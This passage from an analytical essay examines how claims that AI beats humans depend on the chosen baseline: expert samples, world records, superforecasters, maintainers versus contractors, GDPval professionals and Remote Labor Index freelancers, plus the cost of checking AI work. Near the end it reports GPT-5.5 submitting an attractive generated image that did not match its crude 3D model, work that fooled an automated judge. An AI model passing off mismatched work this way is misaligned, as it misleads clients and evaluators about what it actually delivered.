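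The results differ from BrainBench's largely because the tasks differ. Picking the real result out of two, as BrainBench requires, is easier than producing it. The models' accuracy fell when Sehwag and colleagues removed the answer options from their multiple-choice questions.

Most of the human experts had doctorates (74.4%), and the rest had master's degrees (17.9%) or bachelor's degrees (7.7%). These percentages fit a group of 39 people. By the same arithmetic, the group had 19 biologists, 13 chemists and seven physicists. Their scores in the three subjects (23.15%, 8.82% and 26.00%) fit one expert answering each question, with 82 correct answers out of 405. That gives the human score a margin of error of about four points either way. The best model's six-point lead is therefore real but not large, and many of the other models score too close to the experts to tell which did better.

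Sehwag and colleagues write that they matched experts to questions within their area of active research, but their own list of the experts' specialties makes this hard to accept. It includes zoology among the specialties for questions on quantum and atomic physics, and digital technologies in education among those for catalysis. The experts' chemistry score is also suspiciously low. If 40% of the chemistry questions were multiple choice, with one right answer among three or four options, guessing on those and leaving the rest blank would score between 10% and 13%, which is more than the experts got. The chemistry questions may have been unusually hard, since most models also scored poorly on them, but a mismatch between experts and questions is at least as likely.

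The experts had one clear advantage: they could judge which of their predictions were likely to be correct. They rated how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. Their accuracy was about 5% on questions they considered impossible to predict and about 80% on those they considered very feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. A laboratory that acts only on confident predictions would therefore do far better with the experts, even though the best model had higher average accuracy. On BrainBench, by contrast, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy, but Luo and colleagues calculated that confidence from the models' internal probabilities instead of asking for a rating.

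### Doctors without colleagues or reference books

In medicine, both the kind of expert and the working conditions can lower the human score. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step diagnostic exercises. The doctor or AI system starts with a short description of the patient, asks questions and orders tests, each at a price, and then commits to a diagnosis. One language model supplies the findings, and another grades the final diagnosis against the published one.

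Microsoft's system, which makes a language model act as a panel of doctors with different roles, diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly when it ran on OpenAI's o3, and 85.5% in its most accurate setting. The comparison group was 21 practising doctors from the United States and the United Kingdom with five to 20 years of experience. They averaged 20% on a subset of the cases.

The doctors were generalists, mostly in primary care. The journal publishes these cases because they are rare or confusing, and a family doctor who saw one would normally refer the patient to a specialist. The doctors also had to work without search engines, AI tools or other outside sources. Critics objected that doctors ordinarily look things up and consult one another, so the 20% figure is weak evidence of how they perform in practice.

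Microsoft had addressed both points when it announced the results. It acknowledged that doctors normally have colleagues, textbooks and even AI tools, and said it had excluded these resources to allow a fair comparison with raw human performance. On specialists, it argued that no single doctor can cover everything in the journal's cases, whereas an AI system can have both breadth and depth.

The first reply is reasonable for a claim about what doctors can do from memory. The ban also had a practical purpose, since a web search might have turned up the published case and its diagnosis. But the doctors could have been allowed textbooks that would not contain the answer, and a model trained on a large part of the medical literature has, in effect, already had access to them. The second reply shows that one system can cover more specialties than one generalist, which is a narrower claim than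 "better than doctors". Testing whether the system is better than a cardiologist at heart cases would require a baseline from cardiologists.

Researchers can also give experts more help than usual. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in choosing and interpreting experiments, recruited 24 researchers with experience directly related to their tasks. It paid each of them to spend four to 16 hours beforehand reading about the field and writing a short literature review. The people and the AI systems then had the same time limit and computing budget, and the same AI model to write their code. Beating experts who prepared this way is much stronger evidence than beating experts who worked from memory.

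### What beating every expert in a small sample shows

Experts are expensive, so studies often test only a handful of them. Suppose a system outscores all *n* experts in a sample, and let *p* be the share of all such experts that it would outscore. If the sample is random, the chance of beating everyone in it is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. Values of *p* that make this chance smaller than 5% are hard to believe, so the lowest plausible value at 95% confidence is

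*p* = 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

| Experts tested, all outscored | Share of such experts the system outscores, at least |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

A system that beats all five experts in a study may thus lose to almost half of the profession. If a system beats 29 out of 30 experts instead of all 30, the guaranteed share drops from 90% to about 85%. Beating all 21 doctors in Microsoft's study would show that a system outscores at least 87% of similar generalists working under the same restrictions, but would give no figure for specialists.

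*TasteVal* has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the best attempt as the expert baseline. Beating that baseline on a single task is only weak evidence of outperforming experts in general, because the better of two randomly chosen experts outperforms only two-thirds of their peers on average. Wins on many tasks with different experts are much stronger evidence, because weak experts are unlikely to have attempted all of them.

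The formula assumes that the experts are a random sample of their profession, but nearly all studies use convenience samples. Luo and colleagues found neuroscientists through social media, and Rein and colleagues hired freelancers. If the best tenth of surgeons never replied to researchers, a system could beat all 1,000 surgeons in a study and still do worse than a tenth of the profession.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report how they recruited their experts and requires them to state at least the number of experts and their qualifications. Readers can then at least restate the result as a claim about the people tested, such as freelance PhD chemists or British and American family doctors without reference books.

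## Top performers, records and teams

Top performers are identified by their results rather than their credentials, and calling an AI "superhuman" in the strongest sense requires comparing it with them. But the standard they set depends on how many people have attempted the task, how long they practised, and whether they worked alone or together.

A comparison with top performers also depends on how researchers find them. Some choose people with outstanding past results and give them a new test. Others test a sample and take whoever scores highest, which partly selects for luck. Suppose half the variation in scores comes from luck, such as which questions came up. The top scorer among 100 people would then, on average, score only half as far above the mean on a second test. A system that falls short of the highest score in a sample may therefore still be better than the person who achieved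 it.

### How the best score rises with the number of people

If scores follow a bell curve, we can calculate how well the best of *n* people is likely to do. The highest score is below *x* only if all *n* people score below *x*, and the chance of that is

Φ(*x*)<sup>*n*</sup>,

where *x* is in standard deviations above the mean. The expected best score follows from this distribution. The table applies it to a test with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and adds an AI system that scores 140:

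| People tested | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected best score | Chance that the system beats everyone tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 123 | 96% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 138 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 149 | 2% |

This system would almost certainly outperform the best of ten study participants but do worse than the best of a thousand. The expected best score keeps rising as the sample grows, though each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. Among a million people, the expected best is about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean.

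The best score in a small sample is also an erratic standard. With ten people, it typically varies by about nine points from one sample to the next, so two careful studies of the same population can set quite different standards.

On tasks with no maximum score, years of practice can multiply a person's results, so the problem is larger than the bell curve suggests. In some video games, the best players score hundreds of times as much as a competent beginner.

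### A games tester and the world records

One of the best-known claims of human-level AI concerns Atari games. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih et al., 2015) presented DQN, a Google DeepMind program that learned to play 49 of these games from the screen image and the score. The paper compared DQN with a professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played rounds of up to five minutes.

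Researchers usually report such results on a scale where random play counts as 0% and the human baseline as 100%:

100 × (system − random) / (human − random).

DQN reached at least 75% on 29 of the 49 games, which was the threshold for "human-level" in the 2015 paper.

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, replaced the tester with the world records that players had registered online. Three games show how much this changes:

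| Game | Random play | Tester | DQN | World record | DQN relative to tester | DQN relative to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −20.7 | 9.3 | 18.9 | 21 | 132% | 95% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 864 | 1,327% | 46% |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 1,652 | 1,976 | 621,535 | 121% | 0.3% |

DQN beat the tester at all three games. A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, so the record is barely above DQN's average. A skilled player can continue a game of Space Invaders for hours, and DQN's score is a tiny fraction of the record.

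Across the whole set of games, the median world record was about 4,400% on the tester's scale, compared with about 200% for Rainbow, one of the strongest programs of the time. When Toromanoff and colleagues used the records as the 100% mark, Rainbow's median fell to 4.2%, and the program was superhuman in only two games.

Record holders had played for hours, while researchers usually stopped the programs after 30 minutes, but this difference explains little of the gap. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter rules, its median score was 2.6% with the time limit and 2.8% without it, although the number of records it beat rose from one to three. The comparison favours people in another way, because a program's score is its average over many games, whereas a record is a single exceptional game out of all those registered.

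In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program to beat a professional game tester's scores on all 57 games in a standard Atari set. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) disputes that this was superhuman and argues that world records are more representative of the human level. But records show what the most dedicated players can do, so they aren't representative of players in general. The tester's scores don't represent practised players, because two hours of practice is closer to a beginner's experience. Toromanoff and colleagues call these scores a beginner baseline.

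*Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) counts the Atari games in which a program beats the human world record. Its program did so in 22 of 57 games. This count is more useful than a claim to be superhuman "at Atari", because it shows that the best people were still ahead in the other 35.

### Creativity tests

AI systems have also beaten the average person, but not the best people, on tests of creativity. Koivisto and Grassini (2023), in *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, asked 256 people and three chatbots to think of unusual uses for everyday objects. The chatbots' ideas were more creative on average, partly because some of the human ideas were poor, but the best human ideas matched or exceeded the chatbots'. The sample size favoured people in the comparison of best ideas, because 256 participants had many chances to produce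 an exceptional one.

*Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse et al., 2024) compared language models with 100,000 people on a test that asks for ten words as different in meaning as possible. The best model beat the human average, but the more creative half of the people had a higher average than any model.

If scores follow a bell curve, the average of the top half lies 0.8 standard deviations above the overall mean, at the 79th percentile. Fewer than half of people, and possibly as few as 21%, therefore still outscore a model that falls between the two averages.

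Both studies tested models now at least two years old, so they are weak evidence about the best current systems. Even a higher score on the word test might not prove that a model is creative, because the test measures how far apart the words are in meaning, and a simple program could do very well by searching a dictionary for distant words.

### The public and superforecasters

Forecasting allows a cleaner test of top performers, because researchers can choose people for their past accuracy and then ask them about events whose outcomes nobody yet knows. Superforecasters are chosen this way. *ForecastBench* (2024) compares language models with superforecasters and members of the public.

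The benchmark uses two kinds of questions. Market questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events, while a program generates dataset questions from records such as share prices and economic statistics. Forecasters answer each question with a probability. Their Brier score is the average squared difference between these probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

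*Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that, in the first results, superforecasters scored 0.096 and the public about 0.121 (lower is better). The best models scored about 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast on market questions, and 0.136 when they couldn't. With the crowd's forecast, the models were level with the public but clearly worse than superforecasters.

About a year later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the public had fallen from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd. The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better). By then, AI forecasting was superhuman compared with the public but not with superforecasters. The institute, which runs the benchmark, projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

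In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the leading AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

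The leaderboard now uses a scale where 100 is perfect and, according to Epoch AI, 50 corresponds to an uninformed guess. The score is 100 × (1 − √*B*), where *B* is the Brier score adjusted for question difficulty. Lightning Rod, which sells forecasting models, reports in *AI reaches human superforecaster range* July scores of 69.3 for the superforecasters and 67.7 for its own model, in fourth place. Those correspond to adjusted Brier scores of about 0.094 and 0.104.

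"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's data, reports that the superforecasters' score is based on 57 market questions and 521 dataset questions. The two kinds have equal weight in the overall score, so one market question counts about nine times as much as one dataset question. With so few market questions, the comparison could easily miss a real difference.

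The human standard is also old. The superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, so current systems answer different questions, and comparing their scores depends on the difficulty adjustment. As a result, the human score can change without any new human forecasts. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put the superforecasters' Brier score on market questions at about 0.039 in April 2026, which is roughly 80 on the new scale. By August the published figure was 75.6, probably because the adjustment had changed or more questions had resolved. The best AI system scored 75.8 in April, well behind the superforecasters. If its score had stayed the same, it would have been slightly ahead in August, although the adjustment may have changed the AI scores as well.

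Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. A claim based on the 2024 forecasts applies only to superforecasters working under those conditions.

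The baseline also sets a higher human standard because it is the score of the superforecasters' median prediction. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier update called it unfair to compare a single model with a group's median. Like a majority vote of crowdworkers, a median cancels some individual errors and tends to be more accurate than most of the people who contributed to it. The baseline is therefore probably harder to match than a typical superforecaster working alone, and easier to match than a team whose members discuss their forecasts.

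In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one respondent points out that with enough evaluations, some AI system will eventually pass the human mark by chance. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one would pass is 64%. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models were ahead of the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. A month later only one still was, but by July 17 entries were ahead. Chance is a less likely explanation for so many, though entries built on the same models can benefit from the same luck.

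### Professionals and bots in the 2026 tournaments

Tournaments that collect new human forecasts avoid relying on an old baseline. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, runs contests between AI bots and ten of its Pro Forecasters, whom it selects from the best forecasters on the platform.

In the spring tournament, 173 bots answered 297 questions and the Pros answered 99 of them. The bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus formed a team from the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros had not answered, so luck on the shared questions could not help a bot get selected. It then compared the combined forecasts of the two teams. A negative score means that the bots did worse:

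| | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bot team's average score against the Pro team | −1.25 | −0.26 |
| Pros who ranked above every bot | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Pros among the ten best individuals | 9 | 6 |

The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Neither team result is statistically significant, but the bots lost clearly in the second quarter of 2025, with a score of −20.03.

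In the spring, the bot team was about level with the Pro team, but nearly every Pro finished ahead of the best bot. Combining forecasts helped the bots, with the top bot alone scoring −4.51 against the Pro team and the ten-bot team scoring −1.25. Adding weaker members lowers a team's score, as in the summer, when a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. A claim that "AI matches professional forecasters" is therefore better supported for a selected team of bots than for a single bot.

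Individual rankings also depend on whether scores are totalled or averaged. Metaculus ranks forecasters by total score, which rewards answering more questions. A bot called Preseen-Chestnut came 15th in the spring because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. By average score it would have come fifth, ahead of six of the ten Pros, although luck has more effect on an average over fewer questions.

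Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, a separate forecasting contest. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won it for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best.

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies, compares such results to exhibition matches. The results also cover only part of forecasting. The Cup's questions resolve within about four months, so it doesn't test predictions about events years away. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI now equals or beats top human performance on standard questions, but the experts consulted for it thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how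 an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

### Human teams on FrontierMath

Forecasting teams can average their members' answers, but a mathematics problem may need one person's idea and another's specialist knowledge. FrontierMath is a set of 300 problems, ranging from advanced undergraduate level to questions that winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, find challenging. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a 2025 competition at MIT that gave 23 problems to about 40 exceptional undergraduates and specialists, in eight teams of four or five. Each team had four and a half hours and could search the web and write code, but not use generative AI.

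| Solver | Problems solved out of 23 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 4.4 | 19% |
| o4-mini, an OpenAI model | 5 | 22% |
| Best team | 6 | 26% |
| At least one of the eight teams | 8 | 35% |

The model solved slightly more problems than the average team, one fewer than the best team, and three fewer than all the teams combined. With only 23 problems, a lead of less than one over the average team is no evidence of a real difference, and Epoch AI calls the two roughly equal.

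The 35% figure counts every problem that at least one of eight teams solved, while the model had only one attempt at each. If each team had had an independent 19% chance of solving each problem, at least one team would have solved about 81% of them. Together they solved far fewer because different teams tended to solve the same problems, though the extra teams did add some new expertise.

The figure also assumes that someone can pick out the right answer whenever one team has it. A client who received eight different answers would still have to work out which was correct. Combined scores like this measure what the people in a group know between them, which can be more than the group could deliver.

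The average team could have been stronger. None of the eight teams had specialists in all four advanced fields, and Epoch AI thinks people would have done better with more time. It estimates that human performance on the competition was between 20% and 30%.

Estimating a human score for the full benchmark is harder, because 70% of the competition problems were research-level, compared with 40% of the benchmark. Adjusting for this raises the average team's score to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. But the same adjustment predicts 37% for o4-mini, which scored 19% on the full benchmark. If the adjustment inflates the human scores in the same proportion, they should be about 15% and 27%. Epoch AI itself doubts the adjustment, and suggests the easier competition problems were unusually easy for their level.

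Epoch AI nevertheless estimated that the most informative human score for the full benchmark was between 30% and 50%, and thought that AI systems would probably exceed it by the end of 2025. The MIT results are too old to show how today's systems compare with mathematicians, but they are a rare measurement of how much the human standard rises when people combine their answers.

### The champion of every field

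A system that beats the best individual tested on a task performs better than any of those people working alone. If people normally do the task in groups, the system must also beat a good team before it can replace group work. Some claims of superhuman performance set an even higher standard, requiring one system to beat the leading person in every field.

Nobody meets that standard. If a million people compete in each of two unrelated fields, the chance that the same person is best in both is one in a million. For ten unrelated fields, it is one in 10<sup>54</sup>. Talents overlap, so the real odds are better. If skill in each pair of ten fields had a correlation of 0.5, about one person in 100,000 would be in the top 1% of all ten. But being in the top 1% is much easier than being first, and the calculation ignores the fact that someone who spends years becoming the best at one Atari game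 cannot spend those years practicing the other 56.

No single mathematician knows the current research in all the fields FrontierMath covers, so Epoch AI chose problems for its mathematics competition that suited the participants' backgrounds. Epoch AI wanted to compare reasoning, and thought AI was very likely already superhuman on the full benchmark if breadth of knowledge counted.

Failing to beat the champion of every field is weak evidence that a system is below human level, since every human fails too. The standard is useful for checking whether any task remains that some person does better. The broadest question in the survey by Grace and colleagues came close to this standard, since it required machines to beat human workers at every task. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of such machines within 45 years. Other respondents considered machines that could do every occupation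 better and more cheaply, which Grace and colleagues regard as a logically similar question, and their forecast was 122 years. The forecasts may differ because people find it hard to picture a standard that covers everyone's work at once, and imagine something easier when asked about tasks instead of jobs.

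## Which group fits economic claims

In their survey, Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Price belongs in the question because an economic claim about AI is usually a prediction about what buyers will do. Someone who claims that AI can do the work of bookkeepers expects firms to pay for an AI system instead of human bookkeepers.

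This suggests an argument for choosing the reference group:

1. An economic claim predicts what buyers of work will do.
2. A buyer compares an AI system with the worker they could get for the job at a price they would pay.
3. The reference group should therefore be the people who do the job or could be hired to do it, and the comparison should cover quality, time and cost together.

By this argument, average adults are the wrong reference group for most jobs. A publisher deciding whether AI could replace a copy editor can learn little from the OECD's estimate that AI could outperform 90% of adults in literacy, because the publisher would never have hired most of those adults. Credentials matter to the extent that buyers or the law require them, even where they are a poor guide to skill.

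Some economic claims are about what AI could do rather than what anyone will buy, and a comparison of quality may be enough for those. The gap between the two can be huge. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings, but that they compete with people on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Regulation and people's preferences also slow automation, so a system that beats people on quality, time and cost may still not be used.

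### Contractors and maintainers

Even among people who could be hired for the same job, some are many times faster than others. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found this in one of its own code repositories. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe how METR took five recent issues (requests to fix or add something) and compared the staff who maintain the code with outside contractors and three AI models from 2024. Maintainers graded the results from 0 to 1, where 1 meant that they could use the work as it was. They split one issue in two, and contractors' times are available for four of the resulting six:

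| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's grade | Best model's average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1.0 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 | 0 |
| 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes, on a slight variant | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 | 0.02 |

The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Four comparisons are too few to establish the exact ratio, but the gap was almost certainly large. The contractors often had to look up tools that the maintainers used every day. The models didn't need to look up the tools, but they handled the wider context of the code poorly.

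The models did worse than their record on other five-minute tasks would predict, but about as well as expected given how long the contractors took. Issue 11, for instance, only required simple comments in ten files, but no model completed it in about 30 attempts.

This matters for METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human time, that a system completes at a given success rate. To calculate it, Kwa and colleagues fit a curve to each system's results:

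chance of success = σ(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*)).

Here *t* is the time a task takes people, *h* is the system's horizon, *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ converts any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%.

The result depends only on the ratio of *h* to *t*. If a different group of people takes ten times as long on every task, the system's horizon becomes ten times as long, even though the system's performance is unchanged. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Measured against people 5 to 18 times as fast as METR's baseliners, its horizon would have been 6 to 22 minutes.

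The effect on METR's main results is probably smaller than that range, because METR designed most of its tasks to need little background knowledge, which reduces insiders' advantage.

The choice of people also changes forecasts. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites METR's finding that the horizon of leading systems has doubled every four to seven months. If contractors take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, the difference is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. At that rate, a system would reach a one-month horizon in maintainers' time between nine months and two and a half years after it reached one in contractors' time.

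This conversion is rough because a tenfold increase in human time does not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours.

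### Who METR's baseliners are

METR's baseliners are professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Contractors did the longer tasks, and METR's employees did the ones that take seconds.

Kwa and colleagues think the people they timed are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens the measured times, but know less about the code than an employee would, which lengthens them. A two-hour horizon therefore means two hours for a strong engineer who is new to the project.

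The times also come only from successful attempts, which were 286 of the 558 on the longer tasks. Leaving out the failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, so it may understate what AI can do. In the later version of METR's data that Nguyen and Fithian used, about four people usually attempted each task, but 29% of the tasks had no valid measurement, and an expert supplied the time instead.

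Neither contractors nor maintainers are the right group for every buyer. A firm with its own maintainers should compare AI with them, and a firm about to hire a freelancer should compare it with the freelancer. Suppose a buyer lets the AI try first, checks the result, and has a person do the job if the AI has failed. If we ignore the AI's own running time, this saves time only when

success rate > time to check / time to do the job.

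METR's maintainers took 3.5 minutes on average to check a submission, so to save them time on a five-minute fix, the AI would have to succeed more than 70% of the time. Contractors took eight minutes to check, and one of them needed 81 minutes for such a fix, so for them a 10% success rate would be enough. The real thresholds are lower, because easy fixes take less time to check than the average. So a system that succeeds half the time would slow the maintainers down on this fix but save the contractors a lot of time.

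### GDPval and its professionals

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison with hired professionals well beyond software. It covers 44 occupations from the nine largest sectors of the American economy, including lawyers, nurses and property managers. Most of the work in each occupation had to be digital. Professionals with at least four years of experience, and 14 on average, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work and produced a deliverable for each, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet.

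For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared the human's work with an AI system's without being told which was which. They could sometimes guess, because the model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Each comparison took more than an hour. The main result is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which the grader judged the AI's work at least as good as the human's.

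The best model in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, the best was GPT-5.2 Pro at 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI by Brand and Burnham (2026). Developers have released stronger models since.

Counting ties in the AI's favour moves the point of equality above 50%. If a system were exactly as good as the professionals and 14% of comparisons were ties, it would win 43% and lose 43%, for a win-or-tie rate of 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% was well above that, but it doesn't mean that the model outperforms 74% of professionals. A system slightly better than every professional could win nearly every comparison, or only a little over half if graders found the difference hard to see.

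The professionals in GDPval were also more skilled than those many buyers could hire. Patwardhan and colleagues selected them based on their promotions, recognition and management experience, and their past employers include Goldman Sachs and Apple. For a small firm that would otherwise give the task to a recent graduate, a system that performs worse than GDPval's professionals may still be the best option.

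GDPval also makes the work easier by including everything the AI needs in the instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Employees often have to work out such details themselves.

### What checking does to the price

GDPval also shows why cost has to include more than the AI's fee. A task took a professional 404 minutes on average, which is worth $361 at the median wages for the occupations. GPT-5's fee was less than a dollar, or 474 times cheaper. But someone has to check the result, which took 109 minutes and cost $86, and GPT-5 fell short of the professional on 61% of tasks. If a professional then redid those tasks from scratch, the average cost would be

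$0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 ≈ $307,

a saving of only 15%. By the same calculation, GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of comparisons, made the work more expensive than not using AI at all. The success rate at which a model starts to save money is about 24%, the cost of checking divided by the cost of the job. At GPT-5.2 Pro's 74%, the saving would be about half, if checking still cost $86 and the model's fee stayed small.

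Patwardhan and colleagues note that median wages understate the cost of hiring such experienced people. This barely affects the percentage saved, because the same wages apply to the work and the checking. Wages matter more if a senior person checks work that a junior one would have done. If the checker earned twice as much per hour, using GPT-5 would cost about $393 per task, more than paying the junior worker. The calculation also leaves out the cost of serious undetected mistakes and of checking the human's work.

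A professional who uses AI may also be the cheaper alternative to one who doesn't. In the calculation above, a professional who lets GPT-5 try first delivers the work for $307. An AI system that replaces this person completely has to compete with that price rather than $361, and with work that a professional has checked.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with freelancers. Most of the benchmark's 240 projects are jobs that people had already done on the freelance platform Upwork, such as designing a ring or animating an advertisement. The freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the platform and supplied the client's brief, the input files and their finished work.

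Human evaluators judge whether "a reasonable client" would accept the AI's work and whether it meets the brief as well as the freelancer's. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. The best system scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025, only weeks after GDPval had shown AI close to matching professionals. The gap was still wide in February 2026:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
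|---|---|---|
| People compared with AI | Professionals with 14 years' experience on average | Upwork freelancers |
| Average value of their time, per hour | about $54 | about $22 |
| Typical work | Research, writing and office documents | Design, video, audio and 3D models |
| Source of tasks | Professionals wrote them for the test | Mostly completed freelance jobs |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
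| Best AI score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

AI did far worse against the cheaper workers, so weaker people in GDPval can't explain the difference. The kind of work is a better explanation. Brand and Burnham point out that models are generally weaker at images, video and sound than at text, and the Remote Labor Index favours work that evaluators can judge by looking or listening.

Project length doesn't consistently predict how well models do. On GDPval, they do best on tasks of under two hours and worse on longer ones. But on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that success does not fall on projects that take freelancers longer. Current models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music that a skilled professional would write down quickly. A time horizon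 would therefore be a poor summary of AI's ability to do this work.

The Remote Labor Index and GDPval also fit different work arrangements. The Remote Labor Index is close to a client hiring a freelancer to deliver a finished product from a written brief, while GDPval is closer to an office worker delegating one part of a job. Mazeika and colleagues argue that GDPval shows how much AI could assist people, but not whether it could complete whole projects. Brand and Burnham doubt that high scores on either benchmark would show that AI can replace an employee, who also has to clarify goals, respond to feedback and know the company.

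The Remote Labor Index's scores have since risen quickly. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, and *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, gives 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on 10 November. The next best models were Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%. Part of the rise since 2025 comes from better test conditions. The first systems had an hour per project and little relevant software. By July 2026, systems had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI system to criticise their drafts.

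These scores depend on people inspecting the work as a client would. The Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that did not match it. An evaluator would have to open the 3D model to notice the mismatch.

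The automation rate also leaves out cost. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, while half of the freelancers' projects cost $200 or less. If Fable 5 had spent the whole budget every time, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, compared with $633 for the average freelance project. The true figure is lower, because the Center for AI Safety set the budget high enough that most projects would not exhaust it. However, the client's time spent checking the work would add to the cost.

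Mazeika and colleagues combine quality and cost in a measure called autoflation, the percentage by which the total bill for a set of projects falls if clients use AI wherever it succeeds and is cheaper. Suppose freelancers charge $200 for each of ten projects, and an AI system charges $20 and succeeds at two. The bill falls from $2,000 to $1,640, or 18%. But this assumes clients know in advance which two will succeed. If they pay the AI to try all ten, the bill is $1,800 and the saving is 10%, not counting the cost of checking the AI's work.

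### When no professional is affordable

Many people who could use a lawyer or a designer can't afford one. Their alternative to the AI system is doing without, so the standard is criterion-referenced: the system has to be worth its price, even if it performs worse than every professional.

GDPval shows how much the verdict can depend on whether AI work must match a professional's or only be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues had professionals review the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the human. In about 29% of the ratings, the reviewers called GPT-5's work bad or catastrophic. In 23% they preferred it after all, and in most of the rest they called it acceptable but weaker. Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of comparisons, roughly 18% of its work was unusable (29% of 61%). So its work was worse than a professional's most of the time, but usable about four times out of five.

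However, someone without access to a professional may not be able to tell which fifth is unusable. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", for work such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud, and in those cases the person would have been better off without the work.

### When the best workers take most of the income

In some markets, the median worker is the wrong comparison for AI because buyers choose little of what median workers produce. For example, a recording by a great singer costs listeners no more than one by an average singer, so most listeners choose the great one.

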